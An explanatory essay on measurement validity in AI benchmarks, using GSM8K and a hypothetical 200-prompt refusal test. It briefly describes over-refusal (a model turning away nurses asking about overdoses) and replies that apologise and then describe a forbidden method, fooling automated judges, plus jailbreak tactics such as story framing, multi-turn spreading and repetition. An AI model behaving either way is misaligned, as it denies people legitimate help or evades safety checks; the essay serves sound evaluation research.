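# Construct, task, metric and decision in AI evaluation

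## The parts of a benchmark and the decision it informs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to many AI models and compare the results. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and cover subjects from school arithmetic to requests for help with a crime. Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and outside auditors rely on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and that developers of those models take on extra duties.

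A benchmark starts with a *construct*, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty or reasoning. The designers pick a *task*, which is what the model has to do, and break it into individual items. A *metric* is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. The tasks, scoring rules and procedures that stand in for the construct are its *operationalisation*. Someone then makes a *claim* about the model based on the number, and someone acts on that claim, for example by releasing the model or adding a safeguard. That action is the *decision use*. The people who write the questions may never meet the people who act on the score, as when a ministry uses a benchmark that a university group wrote for a different purpose.

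Some claims need no construct because they concern a *criterion*, an outcome that people can observe directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in one textbook. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a model that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One person concludes that it will also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, and another concludes that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Both have the same evidence, but the claim about expert reasoning needs far more.

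GSM8K is a good real example because every part of it is simple. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released 8,500 school mathematics problems and set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. The problems were written by people, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets (six). Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K to illustrate the chain in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if the final answer equals the one in the key.

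Even in GSM8K, the links between construct, task and metric are imperfect. Cobbe and colleagues say that much of the difficulty lies in reading the question properly, so a model that reasons well may still fail by misreading it. A model may also get a multiplication wrong, which is why they gave their own models a calculator. Exact-match scoring gives full credit to a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, and, as *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes, a grader that accepts only "4" will mark "4.00" as wrong. Cobbe and colleagues also estimate that under 2% of the problems are faulty. This hardly mattered in 2021, when the largest models still got many problems wrong, but it matters now that GSM8K is saturated, meaning that strong models score too high for it to tell them apart. Once a model solves 98% of the problems, faulty items could account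 for all its remaining errors.

There is also some evidence that the task requires several steps of working. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to give the final number with no working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they think contamination, meaning that training data included the problems or close variants of them, has probably helped raise scores over the years. They also want an analysis of the errors that models make, and more clarity where readers extend the result to logical reasoning in general. Cobbe and colleagues originally used the benchmark only to find out which of two training methods worked better, and a rough proxy for reasoning is enough for that. A school that buys a mathematics tutor based on the same score is assuming much more, for instance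 that the model can explain its steps to a ten-year-old.

### A worked safety case

Suppose a company writes 200 harmful requests and gives each one to a new model once. A second language model classifies each reply as a refusal or a failure to refuse, an arrangement called LLM-as-a-judge. It classifies 196 replies as refusals, and the company concludes that the new model is safe to release.

| Part | GSM8K | The company's test |
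|---|---|---|
| Construct | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Harmlessness |
| Task | Grade-school word problems | 200 harmful requests, one reply to each |
| Metric | Share of final answers that match the key | Share of replies that the scorer marks as refusals |
| Claim | The model can reason through several steps | The model is safe |
| Decision use | Choosing a training method | Releasing the model |

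The argument can break at any of several links, and mending one does nothing for the others.

The construct is harmlessness, and refusing harmful requests is only part of it. A model could refuse all 200 requests and still tell a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, or reveal a stranger's private details in answer to an innocent question. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, gets a perfect score. Designers of safety suites partly allow for this with separate datasets for bias, toxicity, privacy leakage and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get round a model's safeguards. But people disagree about what harmlessness includes, and Bean and colleagues use it as their example of a construct with a contested definition.

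A model's refusals may reflect more than one tendency. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied how 81 models responded to HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests. If a single tendency to refuse lay behind the responses, one number per model should predict which requests it turns down. Three numbers predicted this much better, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items fit a single tendency least well, since whether a model recites a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Without those items, two numbers still predicted refusals better than one, but by a much smaller margin. The evidence against a single tendency is therefore weaker for the requests that worry people most.

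For the task, the company's staff wrote 200 blunt messages, but real attempts look different. People wrap a request in a story, spread it over twenty turns of conversation, switch languages, or try again. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on isolated single-turn exchanges. The way designers filter prompts can widen the gap between the test and real attempts. HarmEval, an existing benchmark, kept the prompts that an automatic toxicity detector rated as highly toxic, which favours requests that sound vicious, even though someone who really wants help with a fraud has every reason to sound pleasant.

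The metric can fail even if the prompts are perfect. Suppose a person rereads the 196 responses scored as refusals and finds that in 16 of them the model never declined. It apologized, said the subject was sensitive, and then described the method in general terms. The scorer counted the apology as a refusal. If those 16 responses are counted as failures instead, the same model's score drops from 98% to 90%.

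Real scorers differ by far more than that. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took the prompts and scorers of five safety benchmarks, collected replies from 13 open-source models, and ran every scorer on the same replies. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer rated 97% of the replies unsafe, while the other four rated roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flags nearly anything that resembles an answer, while the most lenient one, from JailbreakBench, checks for specific harmful detail. The scorers disagreed about replies that refuse and then explain, among others. Across the experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this result as suggestive because they tested few models. They also cite earlier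 work in which starting a reply with an apology shifted an automated judge's preferences by up to 98%. Evaluators can check an automated scorer by having people mark a sample of the replies and comparing the results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls for this check whenever evaluators automate the scoring.

Even if the company has the right construct, realistic prompts and an accurate scorer, it still has to decide what to do about the remaining 2%. At that rate, it should expect about two harmful requests to succeed if the model is an internal tool that receives a hundred in its lifetime, and about 20,000 if it is a public chatbot that receives a million. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions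 a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in the test can occur routinely in use. The paper also reports that jailbreaks that seem not to work occasionally succeed if repeated often enough. The company sent each prompt only once, so its 196 refusals may include requests that the model would grant on the thirtieth try.

The average also doesn't show which four requests the model answered. It is 98% whether they were about picking a bicycle lock or about nerve agents. NAAIMES recommends worst-case statistics for risk assessment and mean accuracy for questions about typical performance.

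### What the error bar covers

The 2% is itself an estimate. Another 200 prompts of the same sort would have produced a slightly different count, and a confidence interval describes how far the count might wander. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared ways of computing one for small benchmarks. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. With few items it gives intervals that are too confident. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals with a nominal 95% coverage contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

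$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of items, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.98$ and $n = 200$ this gives 95.0% to 99.2%, or about 95% to 99%. The Bayesian interval is almost identical. Over a million harmful requests, then, the company should allow for anything from about 8,000 successes to 50,000. A perfect score would not have settled the matter either. For 200 refusals out of 200 the Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100%, whereas the usual method gives an interval of zero width, as if the company had proved that the model never fails.

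All of this concerns sampling error, the chance variation in which prompts ended up in the test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on these particular questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider population of similar ones. The interval of 95% to 99% is for generalized accuracy. If real attackers write nothing like the company's staff, their requests belong to a different population and the interval doesn't apply to them. The interval also doesn't account for the scorer's mistakes. If the 16 evasions count as failures, the Wilson interval becomes 85% to 93%, which does not overlap with the original one.

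### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Psychologists and educational testers faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports an interpretation or use of a score. There are several kinds of validity, and *reliability* is separate from them. For the company's test, these terms mean the following.

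- Reliability is how closely the company's figure repeats when it runs the same 200 prompts again or has the scorer mark the replies a second time.
- Content validity is a matter of coverage: 150 prompts about drugs and none about fraud would leave most of the subject out.
- The test has predictive validity if models that score higher on it go on to give fewer harmful answers after release.
- Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other tests of refusal.
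- Discriminant validity means that the score comes apart from tests of other things, such as general ability or a plain reluctance to answer.
- External validity is whether the 98% holds up outside the test, in other languages and in long conversations.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens because people use the score, for example that a company whose release hangs on it trains the model to turn away nurses who ask about overdoses (optimisation of this kind can also change what the score means).

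The phrase *construct validity* causes some confusion because papers use it differently. Salaudeen and colleagues use it for one kind of validity among several, whether a test measures the construct, and they place convergent and discriminant validity under it. Bean and colleagues use it for the whole subject.

Reliability is the easiest of these to check and to overrate. A scorer that mistakes every apology for a refusal will do so on every run, so the company will keep getting the same 98%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, calls reliability necessary but insufficient for this reason.

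Convergent and discriminant evidence takes more work, because it needs several tests and several models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell looked for it in ten categories of harm. If privacy is a distinct property, two benchmarks' rankings of models on privacy should agree more than one benchmark's rankings on privacy and fraud. Only four of the ten categories met that condition, all narrowly. Fraud, for example, had an average correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks, against 0.81 with the other categories within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. With 13 models, the narrow passes mean little, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory, but the privacy gap is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. If a company reports a privacy score from one benchmark, that score may depend mostly on which benchmark the company chose.

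Guidance for evaluators tends to work backward from the decision an evaluation will inform. *ECBD* (Liu et al., 2024), a framework for benchmark design, has designers settle the intended uses before they choose which capabilities to test. NAAIMES put the purpose of the evaluation first and the construct second, and add that the construct limits what anyone may claim from the result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) also starts from objectives, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet all of them. If the company had begun with the decision, it would have asked how many harmful answers it could tolerate at its expected traffic, and would have seen that 200 prompts could not show that the rate was low enough for a million requests.

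Researchers share most of this vocabulary but disagree about which link matters most. The four views below differ mainly in emphasis, and some people have signed papers in more than one. On the *concept-first view*, the company should have defined harmlessness explicitly before writing any prompts, and until it does, nobody can tell what the 98% is a percentage of. Holders of the *claim-first view* would examine the claim the company attaches to the number. The score may well support "refuses blunt requests of this kind" without supporting "safe to release". Those who take the *ranking view* care little about the 98% itself and ask whether the test ranks models dependably. On the *latent-trait view*, 200 replies from one model are too few to establish what the test measures. Its holders want the responses of many models to many items, so that they can infer from the pattern how many traits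 lie behind the score, much as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench.

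## The case for defining the concept before building the test

In the company's refusal test, 16 replies opened with an apology and then described the forbidden method in general terms. Whether such a reply is harmful depends on what the company means by harmlessness, and better scoring software can't settle that. On the concept-first view, the company should define harmlessness in writing before anyone drafts a prompt. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argued this for software that scores people, such as defendants and schoolteachers. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to generative AI. It argues that mathematical reasoning and demeaning language are as abstract and disputed as ideology and democracy, which social scientists have spent decades trying to measure.

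A case from American healthcare shows why it is useful to state the concept. Some providers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. The stated aim is to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict future care costs instead. Black patients often had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The researchers could trace the fault because the developers had named "needs" as the target, which made it possible to compare predicted costs with patients' actual health. If the developers had defined need as whatever the model predicts, the researchers would have had no independent measure of need to check the predictions against.

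### Anxiety tests and democracy scores

The idea comes from psychology. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test-makers should investigate before they publish a test, and its main innovation was the term construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the logic in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating, but one who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The relevant evidence includes whether high scorers seem tense to their friends, whether psychiatric patients with anxiety score higher than other people, and whether scores are unrelated to career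 aims, as they should be if the test doesn't measure ambition.

A construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, which Cronbach and Meehl called its *nomological network*. People with different networks for a construct can't rely on the same validation of a test. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and persuade the first that it doesn't.

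Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, addressed the problem in political science, where researchers score countries on democracy without agreeing on what democracy is. They found that scholars had attached 37 different adjectives to the word "validity". They proposed a four-level scheme, and Wallach and colleagues use a variant of it for AI.

### The four levels

The *background concept* is the full range of meanings that people attach to a term. The *systematised concept* is one explicit version that researchers choose and spell out. *Measurement instruments* are the tools used for scoring, such as classifiers, annotation guidelines and rules for combining scores, and the *measurements* are the numbers they produce. Researchers move through these four levels by systematisation, operationalisation and application, in that order. They then interrogate the results, which may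 send them back to any earlier level. A construct, as the term has been used so far, can be either a background concept or a systematised one. Advocates of the concept-first approach complain that most benchmark designers never systematise the background concept.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeans people. The researchers might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt an earlier definition, under which text is demeaning if it carries dehumanising or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a sentence fits it. So the researchers look for observable signs in social psychology and sociolinguistics.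 They find patterns of language such as equating a group with an animal, calling for its members to be treated like animals, and equating the group with an object or a disease.

Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in one output. The researchers also have to say how the indicators combine. In this example they add them up. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times pattern $j$ occurs in output $i$, the total for $N$ outputs and $J$ patterns is

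$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} c_{ij}$$

The concept is now fully systematised, although nobody has scored anything yet. Even the addition involves a judgement, because it gives a comparison with furniture the same weight as a call to cage people, and a model that writes long replies has more chances to add to its total. Someone who objects to either consequence can point to the formula and propose another, which is much harder when the definition exists only inside a trained classifier.

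Next, the researchers operationalise the concept. The choice of who counts the linguistic patterns matters because sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups may notice things outsiders miss, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The researchers write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run pilot studies to find ambiguities, and write the procedure for adding up the counts.

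Researchers need outputs to apply the instruments to, so they have to decide which outputs the result should describe. If they want to know what a typical user will see, they can sample from ordinary use. If they want to build defences, they may prefer outputs that people obtained by attacking the system. If nobody has used the system yet, there is no ordinary use to sample. Replaying messages that users sent to an older chatbot won't quite work, because what people type depends on what the chatbot has just told them. Researchers can simulate users instead, but then they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

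Interrogation covers both the definition and the test built from it. A colleague may notice that the list of patterns has no slurs, which is a matter of *face validity*, or whether the list looks reasonable. Disabled people may point out that it also omits the habit of calling them "inspirational", and an audit of the code may find a bug that drops one indicator from the total. The researchers can compare the counts with a measure of hostile text in general, to check that they aren't just measuring rudeness. They can also use the counts to test a known hypothesis, such as that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints. They should also ask how people will use the counts, because a developer who uses them to suppress demeaning text may also suppress helpful answers to disabled users who want advice on writing about their own lives.

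According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers usually go straight from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation still counts. MATH was designed to test problem-solving and FrontierMath to test contributions to mathematical research, yet people cite both as tests of mathematical reasoning.

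Behaviour that sounds easy to observe can raise the same difficulty. A model *regurgitates* when it reproduces its training data word for word, or nearly so. To report a rate, a researcher has to decide whether a match must be at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long or at least 50, whether a translation counts, and whether to include all reproduced text that appears in ordinary use or only what an attacker could extract efficiently. These choices can matter a great deal in arguments over copyright and privacy.

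### Disputes over meaning and disputes over implementation

Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher who gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the dominant party lost the presidency. A critic may reject the score because they think the researcher misapplied a definition based on free elections, or because they think any definition of democracy should include social and economic outcomes. More evidence about Mexican elections could settle the first objection but would be irrelevant to the second.

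People often miss this difference when the argument is mathematical. COMPAS is a program that the US justice system uses to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed it, replied that Black and white defendants whom it rated as high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of those who don't reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is only 10% of those who don't reoffend.

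In Jacobs and Wallach's view, the dispute over COMPAS was about values. One side thought that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and the other that errors should fall equally across groups. They report that several papers proved that a system like COMPAS can't do both when the groups reoffend at different rates. COMPAS also has an implementation problem. Its makers count a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. People can object to this measure whichever idea of fairness they hold, and evidence about policing is directly relevant to it.

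The same mixture occurs in safety testing. Some of the gap between the scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared may be error, but the scorers also differ in what they count as unsafe. The strictest counts almost any answer, while the most lenient counts only those with specific harmful detail. An engineer who tuned the scorers until they agreed would have chosen one of these definitions, probably without reporting the choice.

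Separating disputes about the definition from disputes about the test also lets more people take part. A disabled person can explain what is wrong with calling disabled people "inspirational" without being able to read a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues want affected groups, policymakers and users to debate the definition in plain language before engineers turn it into code.

Wallach and colleagues depart on one point from Adcock and Collier, who place disputes over the background concept outside measurement validity. Wallach and colleagues apply the same checks to the definition as to the instrument, so a definition of demeaning text can lack content validity if it leaves out slurs. Their broader approach seems better suited to AI companies, because under the narrower one a company could define harmlessness as refusing blunt requests and then pass every remaining check.

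### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues made the fullest count of how often designers do any of this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model then removed papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. In a trial on 50 papers, the model wrongly removed one of the nine that belonged in the review. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522, kept 445, and answered a long list of questions about each.

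Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Bean and colleagues measured how far they agreed with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of papers on which the two agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than they would reach by picking answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate, but the questions that matter most to the concept-first view did worse.

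| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Defines its construct | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Definition is contested (among those that give one) | 47.8% | 0.317 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | 0.146 |
| Offers evidence of its validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% | 0.610 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |

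The 78.2% figure is very shaky because the two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its construct. If each had said yes to a random 78% of the papers, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. The sample is small, so this comparison is rough, but the reviewers evidently had different ideas of what counts as a definition. Supporters of the concept-first view could fairly cite this as an example of their point, since "explicitly defined" is also an abstract property, and the codebook left each reviewer to interpret it.

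Taken at face value, the figures imply that about 59% of the benchmarks have either no definition or a contested one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), an essay on power and injustice in AI evaluation, cites the review and concludes that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes well beyond what Bean and colleagues found. They coded what papers report, so a benchmark counts for or against the field according to whether its designers discuss validity, regardless of how sound it is. A contested definition is also not a defect in itself, since concepts such as fairness and harmlessness have no uncontested definitions.

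Reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. This was one of the more reliable questions, with an agreement of 0.854. A vague definition makes that standard easy to meet, so the result may be weak evidence that the claims are true. Still, blatant overclaiming in the original paper seems to be rare, which suggests that when people read too much into a benchmark, the cause is often a loose definition or later readers' interpretations.

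The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which strongly influence release decisions. More importantly, Bean and colleagues didn't test whether benchmarks with explicit definitions predict behaviour in use any better than other benchmarks do. That comparison matters most to the case for defining the concept first, but neither Jacobs and Wallach nor Wallach and colleagues make it. They rely on argument and on examples of harm, such as the healthcare models.

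Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The first is to define the construct, say what the definition leaves out, and measure the construct's parts separately. Where people can't agree on a definition, designers can at least say what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. Designers should also measure only the construct. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, so a model can lose marks for formatting a correct answer wrongly. Designers should therefore test formatting separately. The items should represent the whole range of the task. Problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they don't test how well a model handles larger numbers.

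The other recommendations are to report the limits of any reused dataset, prepare for contamination by keeping some items secret, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity with an argument from the definition to the final claim. People who reject the concept-first view could accept most of these, because even someone who only wants to rank models needs clean items and error bars. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy the whole checklist, and suggest that designers publish the checklist with an explanation for each recommendation they skip.

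Evidence of change since 2024 is patchy. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) still describes validity as neglected and says benchmark documentation leaves constructs implicit, though this is a general judgement about the field. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found similar problems in research that uses language models to measure social concepts. Checks were limited and inconsistent, most only compared results with another measure of the same concept, and six papers reported no checks at all for a total of eight tasks. One of the new tools, described in *BenchBrowser* (2026), retrieves items relevant to a user's intended use from many benchmarks, so the user can see what the tests cover. This helps people who must use badly defined benchmarks, but it doesn't supply the missing definitions.

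### Cost, delay and disagreement

Wallach and colleagues reply to six objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations more or less work and everybody uses them. They answer that "more or less" is no longer good enough now that people rely on these systems in so many real settings, and that without a shared procedure nobody can tell which results are comparable. This answer is persuasive for a release decision, but much less so for a laboratory that is only choosing between two training methods. Supporters of the claim-first view would add that a company hardly needs a theory of harmlessness if it claims only that its model refuses blunt requests.

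Some researchers also object that they already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues call this a very narrow idea of validity. The labels reflect the labellers' understanding of the concept, and if nobody wrote that understanding down, close agreement with the labels shows only that the instrument reproduces it.

They agree that getting the field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work, answering that complaint with "Correct", but add that any other way of improving matters would too. They say developers with no time or money for social scientists can still use the framework, though they would do well to consult some for high-stakes uses. They expect that developers who already think about their assumptions can write them down quickly. These are reasonable answers about effort, but they barely address delay. A team with two weeks until a release can't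 recruit sociolinguists and run pilot studies. The best reply is probably that a definition can outlast a model. The company could define harmlessness once and use that definition for several releases, replacing the prompts each time.

Language models might also help draft a systematised concept. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) compared two ways of doing this, one using a single model without worked examples and the other using a group of AI agents. Experts assessed the drafts in two case studies, which showed that AI assistance can make systematisation more practical but has limits. A draft saves labour, but somebody still has to choose among the concept's possible meanings. If the company simply accepts the meaning in the model's draft, the affected groups lose the say that Wallach and colleagues wanted to give them.

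Another worry is that people will never agree on how to define concepts like fairness or harmlessness. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that some traditions in measurement require a single agreed meaning before anyone can establish validity, but they side with traditions that only ask researchers to state which meaning they are measuring. Adcock and Collier add that several definitions of democracy are defensible, but a researcher who strays outside the meanings people recognise will lose their audience. They also want researchers to go beyond a one-sentence definition and describe the concept's parts and how it differs from related concepts. Defining a concept this way makes scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing whichever defensible definition leads to a test its model will pass.

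It's also doubtful that definitions always come first, even in successful sciences. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People began with the vague notion that some things feel hotter than others. They found that mercury expands roughly in line with that feeling, that different observers read the column the same way, and that it reveals regularities touch does not, such as stable melting points. A theory of heat later explained why the thermometer worked, and by then nobody treated touch as the standard. Scientists might never have learned what temperature was if they had insisted on defining it before building thermometers.

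The concept-first view can allow for this if "first" means a provisional definition that researchers expect to revise. Wallach and colleagues say that practical limits will often force changes to the systematised concept. Adcock and Collier describe "friendly amendments", which refine a definition without overturning it. For example, some elected governments in Central and South America scored well on procedural definitions of democracy although the army kept control of whole areas of policy. The scores looked wrong to scholars. Because the old definition was explicit, they could see what it lacked, and they added the condition that an elected government must have reasonable power to rule.

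### Whether human constructs fit models

Reasoning, honesty and theory of mind are words for human traits, and a model may have nothing that corresponds to them. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach partly because it requires only a network of relations that researchers can check, not that the construct exist inside the model as a real cause. He recommends drawing up this network before building a benchmark, and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human abilities. In that theory, narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence make up broad abilities such as reasoning, which correlate with one another and with a general factor. Under this approach, a high score on one kind of puzzle would not establish that a model can reason,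 because the concept also involves other tasks and links to abilities such as working memory.

Freiesleben admits that applying a theory of human minds to language models is a substantial assumption. He defends it by arguing that people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, so the technical meaning should start close to that. He also allows that the right network for models may turn out to be different. If it does, the public will draw the wrong conclusions from the word. A more precise technical definition won't help readers who see only the headline score, though a new name might. Wallach and colleagues are more cautious about borrowing. They recommend the social scientists' procedure but warn against simply giving models tests designed for people.

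AI researchers would be borrowing a method that psychologists themselves have seldom used, which is another reason for caution. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown as a result. However, AI researchers can easily run one more benchmark on the same model, as Freiesleben points out, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. That makes the expected relations easy to check, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has begun to do so with correlations among 56 benchmarks.

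## The case for judging each claim and use rather than the test

People will use the company's 98% refusal score for different purposes, however carefully the company defines harmlessness. An engineer wants to know whether last week's training weakened the model's refusals. A manager has to decide whether to release the model, and a school wants to know whether twelve-year-olds can use it unsupervised. On the claim-first view, asking whether the test is valid is pointless until someone says what the score is for. The same 200 replies might be enough evidence for the engineer but almost useless to the school.

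Judging each claim and use rather than the test is the official position in American educational testing. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, defines validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It tells readers not to speak of "the validity of the test" without qualification.

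Suppose a school wants to use a mathematics test to pick pupils for an advanced course. AERA and its partners list six claims the school might need to support: the course requires certain skills; the test covers those skills; pupils would do about as well on a different set of questions; their scores don't depend much on something irrelevant, such as how well they write; success in the course can be judged properly; and pupils with high scores do better in the course. Strong evidence for one claim doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. Even if the school supported all six, it would have to make a new case before using the same scores to judge its teachers.

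### Messick and Kane on meaning and use

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity applies to the meaning of a score and to any action people base on it. He saw two main ways the meaning could be invalid. A test may leave out part of the construct, as the company's did when its staff wrote only blunt requests. Or the scores may depend on something outside the construct, as the company's did when its scorer gave credit for apologies.

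What counts as "outside" depends on the claim. A science exam in difficult English gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of science deserves. But if an employer wants to predict who will do well in a job that involves reading technical manuals, reading skill ought to affect the marks.

Messick also wanted testers to investigate the consequences of using a test. He thought that whether a harm counts against validity depends on its source. Suppose the company trains its model to score well on the refusal test until the model turns away nurses who ask about overdoses. If the test contains no innocent questions about overdoses, the harm comes from a gap in the test and counts against using the test this way. But if a hospital loses a tool it wanted because a sound test shows that the model gives dangerous medical advice, Messick would call the loss a matter of social policy rather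 than validity.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed writing out the whole argument, from the answers to the interpretation of the score and on to its use. Evaluators then check whether the argument is complete and whether each inference is plausible. The company's argument for release might run like this:

1. The scorer correctly tells refusals from other replies.
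2. The 200 prompts are typical of blunt harmful requests.
3. A model that refuses blunt requests will also refuse disguised or repeated ones.
4. Refusing harmful requests is most of what harmlessness requires.
5. The remaining failures are tolerable at the traffic the company expects.

The first two steps support the interpretation that the model refuses about 98% of blunt requests, but the release decision depends on all five. Kane separates interpretation from use. He argues that evidence for an interpretation doesn't justify a use, and that people can reject a use without giving up the interpretation behind it. He also gives consequences more weight than Messick did, since bad enough consequences can make a use unacceptable even if the interpretation is sound.

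Writing out an argument doesn't guarantee that it includes every step. Messick made this point about an earlier example of Kane's, a test that assigned students to either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind the test, but not the practice of adding up the marks, which lets students make up for lacking some algebra skills by being strong in others. The company's list has the same gap, since nobody has justified counting trivial and dangerous requests equally.

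### Borsboom's objection

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By this definition, a bathroom scale is valid for weight because more weight causes a higher reading, even if the scale always reads two kilos too high. Measuring height with a tape measure isn't valid for weight, although taller people tend to be heavier, because gaining ten kilos doesn't change the reading.

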